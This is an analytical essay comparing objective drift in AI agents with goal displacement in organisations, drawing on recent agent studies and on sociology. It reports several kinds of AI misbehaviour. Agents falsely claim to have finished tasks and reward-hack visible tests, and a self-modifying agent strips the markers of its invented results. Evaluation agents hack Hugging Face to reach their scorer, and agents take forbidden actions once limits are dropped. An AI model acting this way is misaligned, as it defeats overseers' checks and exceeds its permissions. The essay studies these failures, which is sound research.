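An agent can also fall short of its goal by stopping too soon, which is easiest to see in tasks with a numerical target. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search a software project for a set number of items, from 10 to 100, that matched a description. A checking program counted only valid items and ignored duplicates. An agent's claim to have finished before reaching the target counted as a false completion.

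Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks that required 50 items. With 100 items, each completed only three of nine tasks. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

An agent that stops at 70 items out of 100 may have miscounted, or searched the same pages repeatedly until it ran out of steps, so it is not necessarily like a planner that quietly replaces a target of 1,000 with 700. Cai and colleagues ran more controlled tests that help to distinguish these explanations. In one set-up, GPT-5.4 completed 11 of 36 tasks on its own. It completed 17 when a program prevented it from stopping early, and 25 when the program also tracked what the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen.

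So stopping early was part of the problem, but losing track of the work was at least as important. This was clearest with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, as about 88 per cent of its submissions were duplicates. In a second kind of task, where agents had to make small corrections to data, they completed no tasks when the program only prevented them from stopping. They completed between 25 and 50 per cent with a program that tracked the remaining work. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from agents that still had the right goal but lost track of what they had done.

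### Working for the score

In many loops, the agent uses a score to judge whether its latest revision is an improvement. It may then find ways to raise the score without improving the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The Texas schools that exempted weak pupils similarly met a measure without serving its purpose.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early demonstration with language models. One copy of GPT-3.5 revised college application essays, and another copy scored them and suggested improvements. After five rounds, the second copy rated the essays much higher than human readers did, and the human ratings fell in the last round. Both sets of ratings kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

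The judge's ratings became too generous during the exchange. They had matched the human readers' ratings of the original essays, and a fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time stayed close to the human ratings throughout. The gap between judge and humans was clearest when writer and judge saw the same earlier rounds, and was no longer statistically significant when one saw more of the history than the other. GPT-4 showed the problem less, and Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to it.

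Later work on coding agents supports this but also finds that the problem persists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated them. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to build a compiler, which translates code for a computer to run, wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead.

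Some of the gap may not be reward hacking, although Zhao and colleagues treat all of it that way. In the case of the memorised table, the agent clearly pursued the score instead of the goal. But an agent that honestly tried to build a database but couldn't get its parts to work together would also show a gap. Larger projects had larger gaps, which fits either explanation.

They also found that further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. But a program can improve even as the gap widens. Suppose it passes 30 per cent of the visible tests and 10 per cent of the hidden ones, and later passes 100 and 60 per cent. It now passes far more of the hidden tests, yet the gap has doubled from 20 to 40 points. Better evidence that an agent has drifted towards the score would be hidden results that stall or fall as the visible ones rise, as happened with the essays.

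*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that in four three-day runs on scientific problems, agents spent much of their time on small adjustments that brought little or no improvement. On one problem, an extra 60 hours of work by Codex made its results on unseen data worse.

An agent may also believe that it is making progress when it isn't. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) measured an agent's changes by the behaviour of simulated users it could not observe. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56 per cent of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When the agent's own verdict decided which changes to keep, the loop ended 19 per cent below the best state it had reached. This was a small pilot with a single agent, but it suggests that overconfidence can move a loop away from its goal even when the agent isn't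 trying to cheat.

Selecting AI agents by score doesn't always lead to more reward hacking, even though it could favour agents that are good at inflating their scores. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a procedure selected successive versions of an agent by score. Later versions did less reward hacking when they wrote code for graphics chips, a kind of task the procedure hadn't used for selection. The paper doesn't identify which changes to the agents were responsible.

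Cheating can be common enough to distort evaluations of new models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to a July 2026 article by eWeek, a technology news site, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

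### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score them. The main motive was learning about or gaining access to this scorer for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. An AI made these classifications, and METR did not check them in detail. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they often started looking for ways to cheat after getting stuck. They often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised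 them to go beyond it, so this was objective drift, at least for agents that had begun by working within the rules. It is harder to say whether their goal also changed, because an agent that had wanted a passing score all along would have kept that goal and dropped only the limits on how to pursue it. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others cheat, and for them the group's success had become a goal in itself.

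## Is drift in AI agents the same thing as goal displacement in organisations?

Drift in AI agents is only partly the same as goal displacement in organisations. Both can result from how a replanning loop works, whoever is running it. But officials who displace a goal often gain from the change and could usually still name the old goal, whereas many agents have simply lost an instruction. Organisations and agents are most alike when they work towards a score.

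### What the loops share

A subgoal is usually easier to see than the goal. A youth club can count its members but not the character it has built, and a coding agent can see which tests its program passes but not whether the program will suit its users. Those who do the work also write the record of it. Members of Michels's party relied on their officials' summaries, and an agent relies on its own summaries after compaction. Finally, planners naturally compare a new plan with the last one, so the clinic's target could fall by 5 per cent at a time without a warning.

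These features can cause drift even if nobody wants it. The clinic's target would have fallen just as far if a manager had applied the rule instead of an AI planner. The comparison is sound to this extent, and lessons about baselines in weapons programmes also apply to agents.

### Losing the limits and keeping the goal

Merton's official clings to the rules and loses sight of their purpose. An agent that has lost a constraint does the reverse, pursuing the goal without the limits. Merton described both extremes in an earlier essay about whole societies, *Social Structure and Anomie*. In some groups people care only about the goal and use any means that work, while in others the means become ends in themselves, as they usually do in goal displacement. An agent that deletes emails without permission resembles the first kind of group, so it is a poor example of goal displacement, although it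 is still an example of objective drift.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm a missing constraint can do by giving five models simulated office tasks under time pressure. In one task, the agent could prepare to undo a faulty software release but needed the release owner's approval to go ahead. The researchers replaced the agent's record with a summary that left out such limits, and partway through the task they offered it a tool for overstepping them. Across ten kinds of task, agents overstepped in 62 per cent of 250 runs. No agent overstepped when the researchers repeated the runs with the original limits in view.

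The result is so clear partly because the researchers deliberately left out the limits. An agent with no sign that it needs approval may reasonably assume it doesn't. They also found that agents never overstepped when the summary kept the limits and did so in 87 per cent of runs when it didn't, but this comparison used only the four tasks with the highest rates of overstepping.

Forgetting can't explain all the overstepping in another part of the study, which used six other kinds of task. Agents overstepped in 55 per cent of runs when the limits were missing and the tool was available, but also in 28 of 300 runs when the limits were visible. The totals for each task imply that all 28 came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a research file without contacting an outside service. It contacted the service anyway in 28 of 50 runs. Ying and colleagues associate this task with agents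 running out of permitted routes, much like the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat after getting stuck.

### Pay, standing and scores

The party officials Michels described had a lot to lose. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) notes that the party offered its paid officials social mobility and relative affluence, even as it failed to change the hierarchies of the wider society. These officials would still have needed their salaries if someone had reminded them of the party's revolutionary goal.

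An agent has no salary or career, but a trained tendency to seek high scores could steer it much as a bonus steers an employee, whether or not it enjoys anything. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing tests or pleasing a grader, and nearly all the agents METR examined after the Hugging Face attack showed interest in the program that would score them. The agents that passed visible tests without building a working program are therefore the closest match to the Texas schools.

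### Years and hours

Organisations typically drift over years, while agents drift within hours. Much of this difference disappears if we count revisions instead of time, because an agent can revise its plan more times in an afternoon than a committee does in a decade.

But over the years, an organisation's staff leave, and newcomers learn the job from colleagues who already pursue the new goal. People also build careers on that goal. Neither happens in an agent's short run. A political party can't be restarted, whereas an agent's next run can start from the original instructions with an empty record, provided it doesn't read notes from the previous run.

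Agents don't always drift gradually. According to *The Horizon Gap*, capable models in the vending-machine simulation usually made a profit, but when a run went wrong, the agent got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. This looks more like a breakdown than the slow change of purpose that Michels and Selznick described.

A group of agents is more like an organisation than a single agent is, because its members can pass goals to one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face from another agent, not from a human. The agency Selznick studied also adopted other people's aims, but it did so to win their support.

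### Habits from training

An official's habits keep developing on the job, where promotion rewards the caution Merton described. A language model's habits come from its training, and running it in a loop normally changes only what the model reads, such as the record, its notes and its files, and not the model itself. So if an agent drifts during a job, the cause must be that material, the habits from its training, or how the two interact.

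The two can interact, as in the coding agents that broke rules favouring speed over security but rarely broke rules favouring security over speed. While preparing messages for their simulated fund manager, Arike and colleagues noticed something similar: appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show, influenced the agents more than blunt demands did.

They also discuss "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts a subgoal, such as making money, as a permanent goal. This would be the closest counterpart to a means becoming an end in an organisation. Their experiments can provide only early signs of it, because they tested goals given in a prompt rather than goals a model had acquired in training.

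### A learner that stops one step short

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows mathematically how training could produce this kind of mistake. The learner in the paper can be in one of three states: waiting, at a subgoal or at the goal. It receives no reward while waiting, and each time it tries to move on, it reaches the subgoal with a small probability, ε. It loses 1 point for each step it spends at the subgoal, where it can either stay or move on to the goal. At the goal, it receives a large reward, M, and then returns to waiting.

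Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01, so the learner waits 100 steps on average. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99 points, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result.

Now suppose one error in the training reward gives the learner 5 points for each step at the subgoal instead of taking 1 away. A full round then seems to earn 105 points, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the subgoal seems to earn 5 per step. The learner therefore goes to the subgoal and never leaves.

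| What the learner does | Apparent reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on to the goal every time | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays at the subgoal | 5 | −1 |

By the true reward, this is the worst possible result. The error is small compared with the goal's 100 points, but the learner can collect 5 points at every step and the 100 only once in about 102 steps. With these numbers, any reward above about 1 point for the subgoal would trap the learner. The trap depends on the long wait, because a learner that received 5 points at the subgoal would still go on to the goal if the average wait were shorter than 19 steps.

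Such an error can arise when a system learns what people want from their choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards ignores the second possibility and treats the vegetables as good in themselves. Marklund and colleagues describe the resulting mistake as a mixture, leaving aside differences of scale:

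learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The value of a state is the long-run reward it leads to, relative to the average. β measures how much the learner confuses reward with value. In the example, the subgoal is worth about 97 points more than waiting and the goal about 99 points more, because someone at the subgoal is only one step from the goal. A β of just over 2 per cent is enough to trap the learner. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β above zero leads to the same failure if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that the common method can learn value alone, a β of 1, if it is trained only on choices that people who are thinking ahead make between single steps.

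### Does this happen to agents at work?

The proof assumes that the learner has unlimited time, finds the best strategy for its learned reward and can stay at the subgoal forever. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat, but they leave a general proof to later work. They give a real example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on learned rewards stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once.

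Most office work differs from this example because jobs end and someone would probably notice an agent repeating one step all day. More importantly, the mathematics describes what a system learns in training, whereas an agent at work usually isn't learning from rewards. The example could help to explain why a model starts a job with a tendency to seek high scores, but not why an agent obeys an instruction until a summary leaves it out.

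In one respect the example fits Michels's party better, because officials can go on building the party every year, while a revolution happens once at most. The comparison is loose, though, since the officials weren't maximising a formula and many members seem to have liked the result.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, takes a calmer view of subgoals, borrowing Aristotle's idea that an end makes certain means necessary, as building a house requires bricks (hypothetical necessity). An AI system with a long task and few resources may start acquiring more without being asked. Other subgoals may arise by accident, when a system's training, a user's request and the surroundings combine unexpectedly. Fourie concludes that developers should manage such goals, for instance by limiting an agent's actions or how far ahead it plans, because the goals cannot be removed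 like software bugs.

This is convincing for subgoals that still serve the goal. The clinic's planner can hardly add appointments without seeking more rooms. But the trapped learner's subgoal no longer serves any goal, and correcting the learned reward would free the learner. Losing an instruction also seems to be an accident of the kind Fourie describes, yet Ying and colleagues could undo the effects by restoring the instruction. It may be impossible to prevent every accident, but some have simple remedies.

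### Has the agent forgotten, or changed its aim?

If an agent has forgotten an instruction, restating it should restore the behaviour. A reminder would not change the trapped learner's behaviour, because the learner never lacked information about the goal. In the inbox experiment, a reminder prevented many but not all of the deletions, so forgetting was probably only part of the cause. The fairest version of this test restores the original wording in its original place, because a new reminder just before a decision also adds emphasis.

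Another test is to ask the agent what its goal is. If it answers correctly and still departs from the goal, it hasn't forgotten it. Several models that took over a fund that had drifted stated the goal correctly but still departed from it. But an agent that can't state a rule may still follow it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that training a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for listing those constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

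Asking an agent to state its constraints can also make it worse at following them. In *StateWise* (2026), researchers told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to list the constraints in force before giving each answer. Its list was right only 0.3 per cent of the time, and it followed fewer constraints than when it answered without listing them. Larger models may do better, but it seems safer to ask a copy of the agent.

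An agent that knows its goal may miss it because it fails to turn what it knows into the right action, not because it has adopted a new goal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using a simple maze where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its preferences from its moves. They then measured how far each move fell short of the best one, given those beliefs and preferences.

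The average shortfall dropped from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, even though the estimates of its position became less precise. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use the information it had. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. The method is still rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45 per cent of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

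Menon and colleagues found a similar benefit from reasoning when they rewrote the goal in the system prompt. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version that reasons before acting switched to the new one. The standard version may not have detected the change, or it may have detected it and continued as before.

### Which explanation fits which evidence

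Other changes can test the remaining explanations. Removing the record of earlier choices shows whether an agent was copying them, and swapping the values in a rule shows whether training has made the agent favour one. For people, the most useful test is often to change what they stand to gain. Texas administrators presumably understood the purpose of schools, but they exempted more pupils when doing so could improve their school's rating.

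| Likely cause | What should reduce the drift | Evidence it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Restoring the instruction | Agents that overstepped after a summary left out a limit |
| Copying earlier choices | Removing the record of those choices | Fund-managing agents after a long subgoal or a takeover |
| Habits from training | Further training, or a rule that doesn't conflict with the habit | Coding agents that put security before speed |
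| Working for a score | Changing or hiding the score | Texas schools, and agents that passed only the visible tests |
| Self-interest | Changing what officials stand to gain | Michels's party officials |

Real coding sessions are harder to classify. Salle and colleagues tracked constraints in sessions with Claude Code. Half of the constraints that were lost never became relevant again, so losing them could do no harm. Forgetting may have mattered most for instructions about how to work. The agent violated 4 of the 7 that were lost and became relevant again, compared with 3 of the 19 that survived, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. In their other tests, most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before the first compaction, so forgetting is a poor explanation for those violations.

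Merton's officials don't fit neatly into the table either, because we can't tell from his essay whether reminding them of the rules' original purpose would change what they did. If they hadn't noticed that the rules had replaced that purpose, a reminder might work as it does on an agent that has lost track of its goal. But if they had come to value the rules for their own sake, they could agree with the reminder and carry on as before.

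## When is changing the objective the right thing to do?

It can be right to change an objective when it has been achieved, has become impossible or has lost its purpose, or when the principal discovers that they want something else. Poor results are a weaker reason, because the plan may be at fault. An AI agent can also make the mistake of keeping an old objective after its user has changed it.

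### A charity that achieved its goal

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against polio. In 1951 Jonas Salk, whose research the foundation funded, began developing a vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) reports that the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself that year to the head of a car company whose car was about to become obsolete.

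O'Connor's staff started looking for a new cause before the old one was finished. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for them, and a Columbia University research bureau interviewed 234 local chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The staff drew up 28 criteria and identified 16 neglected health problems. They rejected care of old people partly because they thought it would bore the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little to do. They settled on arthritis and birth defects. O'Connor announced the change at a press conference in July 1958, three years after a trial showed the vaccine worked.

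The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation before it had chosen a new goal, and in *The Volunteers* (1957) he predicted that it would adapt well because its volunteers had already made it more than a polio charity. Banton and Sills, in *Voluntary Associations*, consider the prediction correct, since the foundation was still successful in 1967. They call such a change "goal succession", a term from Peter Blau's 1955 study of two government agencies. It means that an organisation finds a new goal after it has reached the old one or events have made the old one irrelevant, whereas in goal displacement the old goal still needs work.

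Sills was not quite an outsider, since Anderson's review, also titled *The Volunteers*, makes clear that he worked at the Columbia bureau the foundation had hired. His test of success is also questionable. Banton and Sills count the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) as a success because it grew after shifting its emphasis from evangelism towards sport and social life. They count the Townsend Organization, which had campaigned for old-age pensions, as a failure because it lost most of its appeal and ended up selling goods to keep itself going. Growth shows that an organisation has adapted, but an evangelical founder of the YMCA might have seen its growth as a defeat.

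Critics suspect that the polio foundation was mainly trying to save itself. *The March of Dimes Syndrome*, a City Journal opinion piece whose title uses the foundation's present name, argues that its leaders found a new cause to keep it going. One of the 28 criteria partly supports this view, since it favoured problems that suited the foundation's way of raising money. But the foundation also had thousands of local chapters and experience in virus research, and closing it would have wasted them.

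The leaders also made the change in public, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving, and many did. Donations fell for ten years after the vaccine's success, recovered only once the foundation had narrowed its work to birth defects, and didn't regain their 1954 level until the 1980s. The change was hardest on polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for their care, but by 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and he ended the payments in 1960. The foundation had a good reason to change its goal and was open about it, but it still broke a commitment that people had relied on.

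### Finding out what one wants

The foundation had a clear goal until it achieved it, but people often start without knowing what they want. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an official who has to make policy on inflation. In theory, he could rank everything society values, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then work out which of all possible policies serves those values best, but this would take an enormous inquiry. He could instead start with the simple goal of keeping prices level, consider one or two other goals, and ignore the rest for now. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a summary for students, explains that in this second approach the choice of goals and the analysis of what to do are "closely intertwined".

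Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* compares Lindblom with pragmatist philosophers such as John Dewey, who held that people can define their purposes only in a concrete situation. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey retold Charles Lamb's story of villagers who discovered roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and then burned down a house whenever they wanted more. Roast pork is good, but people can't tell whether it is worth having until they know what they must do to get it. Similarly, the clinic's managers asked for 1,000 extra appointments before they knew what the last hundred would require. If staff would have to work every weekend to provide them, the managers may reasonably decide that 900 is enough.

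*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 mathematicians worked out what to ask for during three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluation function to score the results. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, often starting with short trial runs and changing the set-up several times before a long one.

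One mathematician using AlphaEvolve wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible. The score counted only planes, so it didn't show when the search was getting close. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges would have shown progress, but the mathematician pointed out that a 99 per cent solution can be very different from a complete one. A member of the research team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search explore incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. Another user found that AlphaEvolve had created its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

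This is good evidence that people need several attempts to state a goal. It is weaker evidence for Dewey's larger claim, because the users typically began with a clear mathematical aim and mostly changed how they measured it. Bäuerle and colleagues also built the interface they were studying. Still, their set-up separates setting the objective from pursuing it, which are easy to confuse in a replanning loop. The mathematicians could revise the evaluation function as often as they liked, but AlphaEvolve could not modify it.

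### When to let go of a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to state exactly when an agent should drop a goal. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque define a persistent goal as one that the agent believes it has not yet reached, and keeps until it believes the goal has been reached or never can be. They add a version for goals that depend on a reason, which the agent may also drop when it believes the reason no longer holds. If the clinic wants more first appointments only because its waiting list is long, and a new hospital takes over the list, the planner can drop that goal.

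This list does not include falling short of the goal, so a planner that delivers 700 of 1,000 appointments has to keep the goal unless it concludes that 1,000 is impossible. This is stricter than the rule that moved the clinic's target halfway towards each result.

However, the definition depends on what the agent believes, and agents are often wrong about their own progress. The planner that mistook missed appointments for a limit on capacity could have dropped its goal in good faith. The definition also leaves open what to do next. Once the vaccine worked, the polio foundation could stop fighting polio, but closing would have been as proper as taking up birth defects, so someone still had to choose between them.

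Many AI systems lack even a rule for stopping. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) notes that loops in which agents improve themselves usually run for a fixed number of rounds or until the money runs out. In one run on a question-answering test, performance stopped rising after the first few rounds, but the loop went on to round 40. Extra rounds waste money and give the agent more chances to learn the test's quirks.

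### How often to reconsider

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied when an agent should reconsider its plan. Their agent moved around a simulated grid with obstacles, where holes worth points appeared and later vanished. It chose a hole, planned a route and walked there to collect the points. They measured the share of available points it collected as they varied how fast the grid changed, how long planning took and how many steps the agent took before reconsidering. A "bold" agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step.

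Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent too much time planning. As changes became more frequent, the cautious agents caught up, and they could do better than the bold ones when planning was quick, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events. An agent that sticks to its plan unless its hole disappears avoids much of the bold agent's wasted walking without the cautious agent's constant planning.

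A rough calculation shows why the best rate depends on the pace of change. Suppose a team spends half an hour on each review, and its current task becomes pointless about once every 100 working hours. The team then works in vain until the next review, for half the interval on average. If it reviews the task every T hours, it loses this much of each hour:

time lost = 0.5 ÷ T + T ÷ 200

The team loses the least time, 10 per cent, when it holds a review every ten hours (T = 10). Reviewing every two hours would use up 26 per cent, nearly all of it on the reviews. If tasks became pointless four times as often, the best interval would fall to five hours.

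The agents in this experiment changed only their subgoals, and their objective was always to score points. An objective should probably be reviewed less often than a plan, since other people arrange their work around it. A clinic can try a new reminder system every week, but if it redefined its purpose every week, the staff would struggle to finish anything. AI training has a similar difficulty. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues for letting language models adjust a learning system's rewards during training, for example when a robot earns points for grasping by repeatedly touching objects without lifting them. A human might need days or weeks to diagnose that problem and retrain the robot. But the paper also warns that changing the reward frequently may destabilise learning.

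### Agents that revise their own objectives

Since late 2025, researchers have built agents designed to change their own objectives. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called SAGA. It addresses a familiar problem in drug design: a program that looks only for molecules a model predicts will kill bacteria finds molecules that score well because of the model's errors and would make poor drugs. SAGA automates the work of the chemist who notices this, adds a condition and runs the search again.

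An inner loop searches for the candidates with the best scores, and an outer loop then changes what those scores measure. In the outer loop, one agent analyses the candidates, a second proposes new objectives and sets their weights, and a third writes the scoring code. The outer loop starts from a goal that the user writes in ordinary language, such as finding a new antibiotic that is potent, safe and possible to make, and it doesn't revise that goal. So most of what Du and colleagues call objectives are subgoals and measures.

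In the antibiotic project, the analysing agent found that the molecules with the highest predicted activity tended to look less like drugs, and many contained chemical groups the body quickly breaks down. The planning agent responded by adding a score for stability in the body. A version of the system that couldn't change its objectives kept maximising predicted activity, and its molecules looked much less like drugs.

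Du and colleagues then made 28 of SAGA's molecules and tested them on *E. coli* bacteria. Four reduced the bacteria's growth by more than 80 per cent when combined with a substance that makes the outer membrane easier to get through. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose, and it still needs to be more potent. In a second project, 3 of 24 small antibodies bound to their target, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. These are starting points for drug development. But the laboratory tests covered only SAGA's designs, so they can't show how much of the success came from revising the objectives, and the evidence for that comes from computer-generated scores.

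Even under a fixed goal, the outer loop can make decisions that belong to the user. In designing a chemical plant to separate two liquids, SAGA started with the objective of a pure product and added others, such as low building costs. The designs became much cheaper and the purity varied slightly, which Du and colleagues attributed to a partial conflict between the objectives. Choosing the weights means deciding how much purity to trade for a given saving, which the user hadn't specified, though most engineers would probably accept a trade like this one.

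How much scientists check such decisions depends on the mode. In "co-pilot" mode, they can revise both the analysis and the proposed objectives in every round. In "semi-pilot" mode, they comment only on the analysis, and in "autopilot" they do neither. Autopilot often did about as well as the other two, though the plant designs varied more when people were less involved. In every mode, Du and colleagues judged the results by measures the system had not seen during its run.

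Those hidden measures matter because an agent that writes its own test can make the test easier. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that produces modified versions of itself. One version was supposed to stop inventing results for tools it hadn't used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the invented results. According to the paper, more effective search makes this problem worse when the test is flawed, because the system finds the flaw sooner.

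Other designs set different limits on what can change. The agent in *Organon* (2026) can change its search method, tools, memory and instructions, but not the definition of the problem. *Habitats* (2026) goes much further than SAGA and evolves the rewards themselves, favouring variety, to build a stock of behaviours that may be useful for tasks nobody has set yet. Producing new rewards would be drift in the clinic's planner, but it isn't in *Habitats*, because that is the system's assigned task.

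### When the user has already changed the objective

An agent that revises its objective only with permission can still go wrong if it fails to notice when it has permission. Zhang and colleagues measured this with a benchmark called IntentFlux, in which a simulated user reveals a task over many turns. Along the way, the user asks for something they later replace, such as a different programming language, or adds a condition they later withdraw. The researchers kept a withdrawn condition in the benchmark only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating what they now want.

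Eight models attempted the same 125 tasks, once in a single message and then as conversations with more and more changes. The table shows the share of tasks each model got entirely right.

| Model | Single message | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 23.2% |
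| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 22.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 23.2% |

Every model lost more than half its successes when there were many changes, and the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop. In a control test with Qwen3.5-122B, the user gave the final task at the start and then spent the same number of turns confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when the user gave the task in a single message and 0.469 when the conversation included real changes.

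Not all of these failures happen because the agent is still following an old request, though. Zhang and colleagues read the conversations and found that agents often correctly left out a withdrawn item but failed for another reason. In tasks that required calling a function, a common mistake was to put the user's new value in the wrong place. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents handle changes of mind in general, including whether they keep serving the old objective.

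Summarising the conversation helped little. Two programs that compress the record scored 0.354 and 0.392 on conversations of medium difficulty, against 0.367 with no compression, perhaps because a summary can contain both the old request and the new one. Zhang and colleagues then had a second model keep a list of what the user currently wanted and delete any conclusions that rested on withdrawn requests. This raised the score to 0.467, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below the score for a single message. In a later comparison, an ordinary recap of the conversation did about as well as the second model's list, so the benefit may come mostly from the reminder itself.

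The user can supply that reminder. In a separate test where agents handled deliveries and travel bookings, the score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user changed their mind, but reached 0.720 when the user then restated the whole request at the end. The share of tasks completed perfectly stayed at 19 per cent throughout, so the restatement improved only partial results.

People also change their minds after long gaps. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, tested agents that watch for something the user wants, such as a suitable house, and report back when they find it. In the harder cases, the user responds to the first find by asking for something slightly different, and the agent has to replace its old reminder. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 98 per cent of the simple cases and 72 per cent of the harder ones. A smaller model trained for the task completed 85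 per cent of the harder cases, but there were only 54 of them, so the difference is just seven cases.

These results complicate the advice to keep an original baseline. An agent that trusts the first request over every later message will ignore its user's changes to the objective. As with the government's IT projects, the agent can keep the original for comparison while working from the latest authorised version.

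### The clinic's three changes

Unlike a new subgoal, a change to the goal or a constraint needs a reason of the kind Cohen and Levesque describe, or a principal who has learned something and now wants a different result. The principal has to make the decision, knowing the old objective, and the people who rely on the plan should hear about the change and any promises it affects. A change that improves the planner's own figures, as all three of the clinic's changes did, needs stronger evidence than one that makes the planner's work harder.

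When the planner lowered the target from 1,000 appointments to 700, it had evidence that its current methods produced 700, but none that 1,000 was impossible. It could have forecast 700, kept 1,000 as the target and told the managers what closing the gap would take. If they had then decided that the last 300 appointments weren't worth it, the lower target would have been a sound revision.

Counting nurses' phone calls as appointments is the most defensible of the three. The clinic may have discovered that it had always wanted new patients to get advice quickly, and that a call often does this better than a visit three weeks later. That would be the kind of learning Dewey had in mind. To find out, the clinic would need to compare outcomes for patients who get a call with outcomes for those who get a visit. Until the managers decide whether calls count, the planner should report 700 visits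 and 300 calls separately, because reporting 1,000 appointments would make that decision for them.

Nobody had a reason to drop the protection for follow-up visits. A summary left it out, so the planner never weighed the 300 follow-up visits against the 300 new ones. The managers might have agreed to the exchange if the planner had asked, and they could still approve it from now on. Their approval wouldn't mean that anyone had decided on the earlier cuts, and the clinic would still have to call the patients whose follow-up visits it had given away.

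## Who should be allowed to change the objective?

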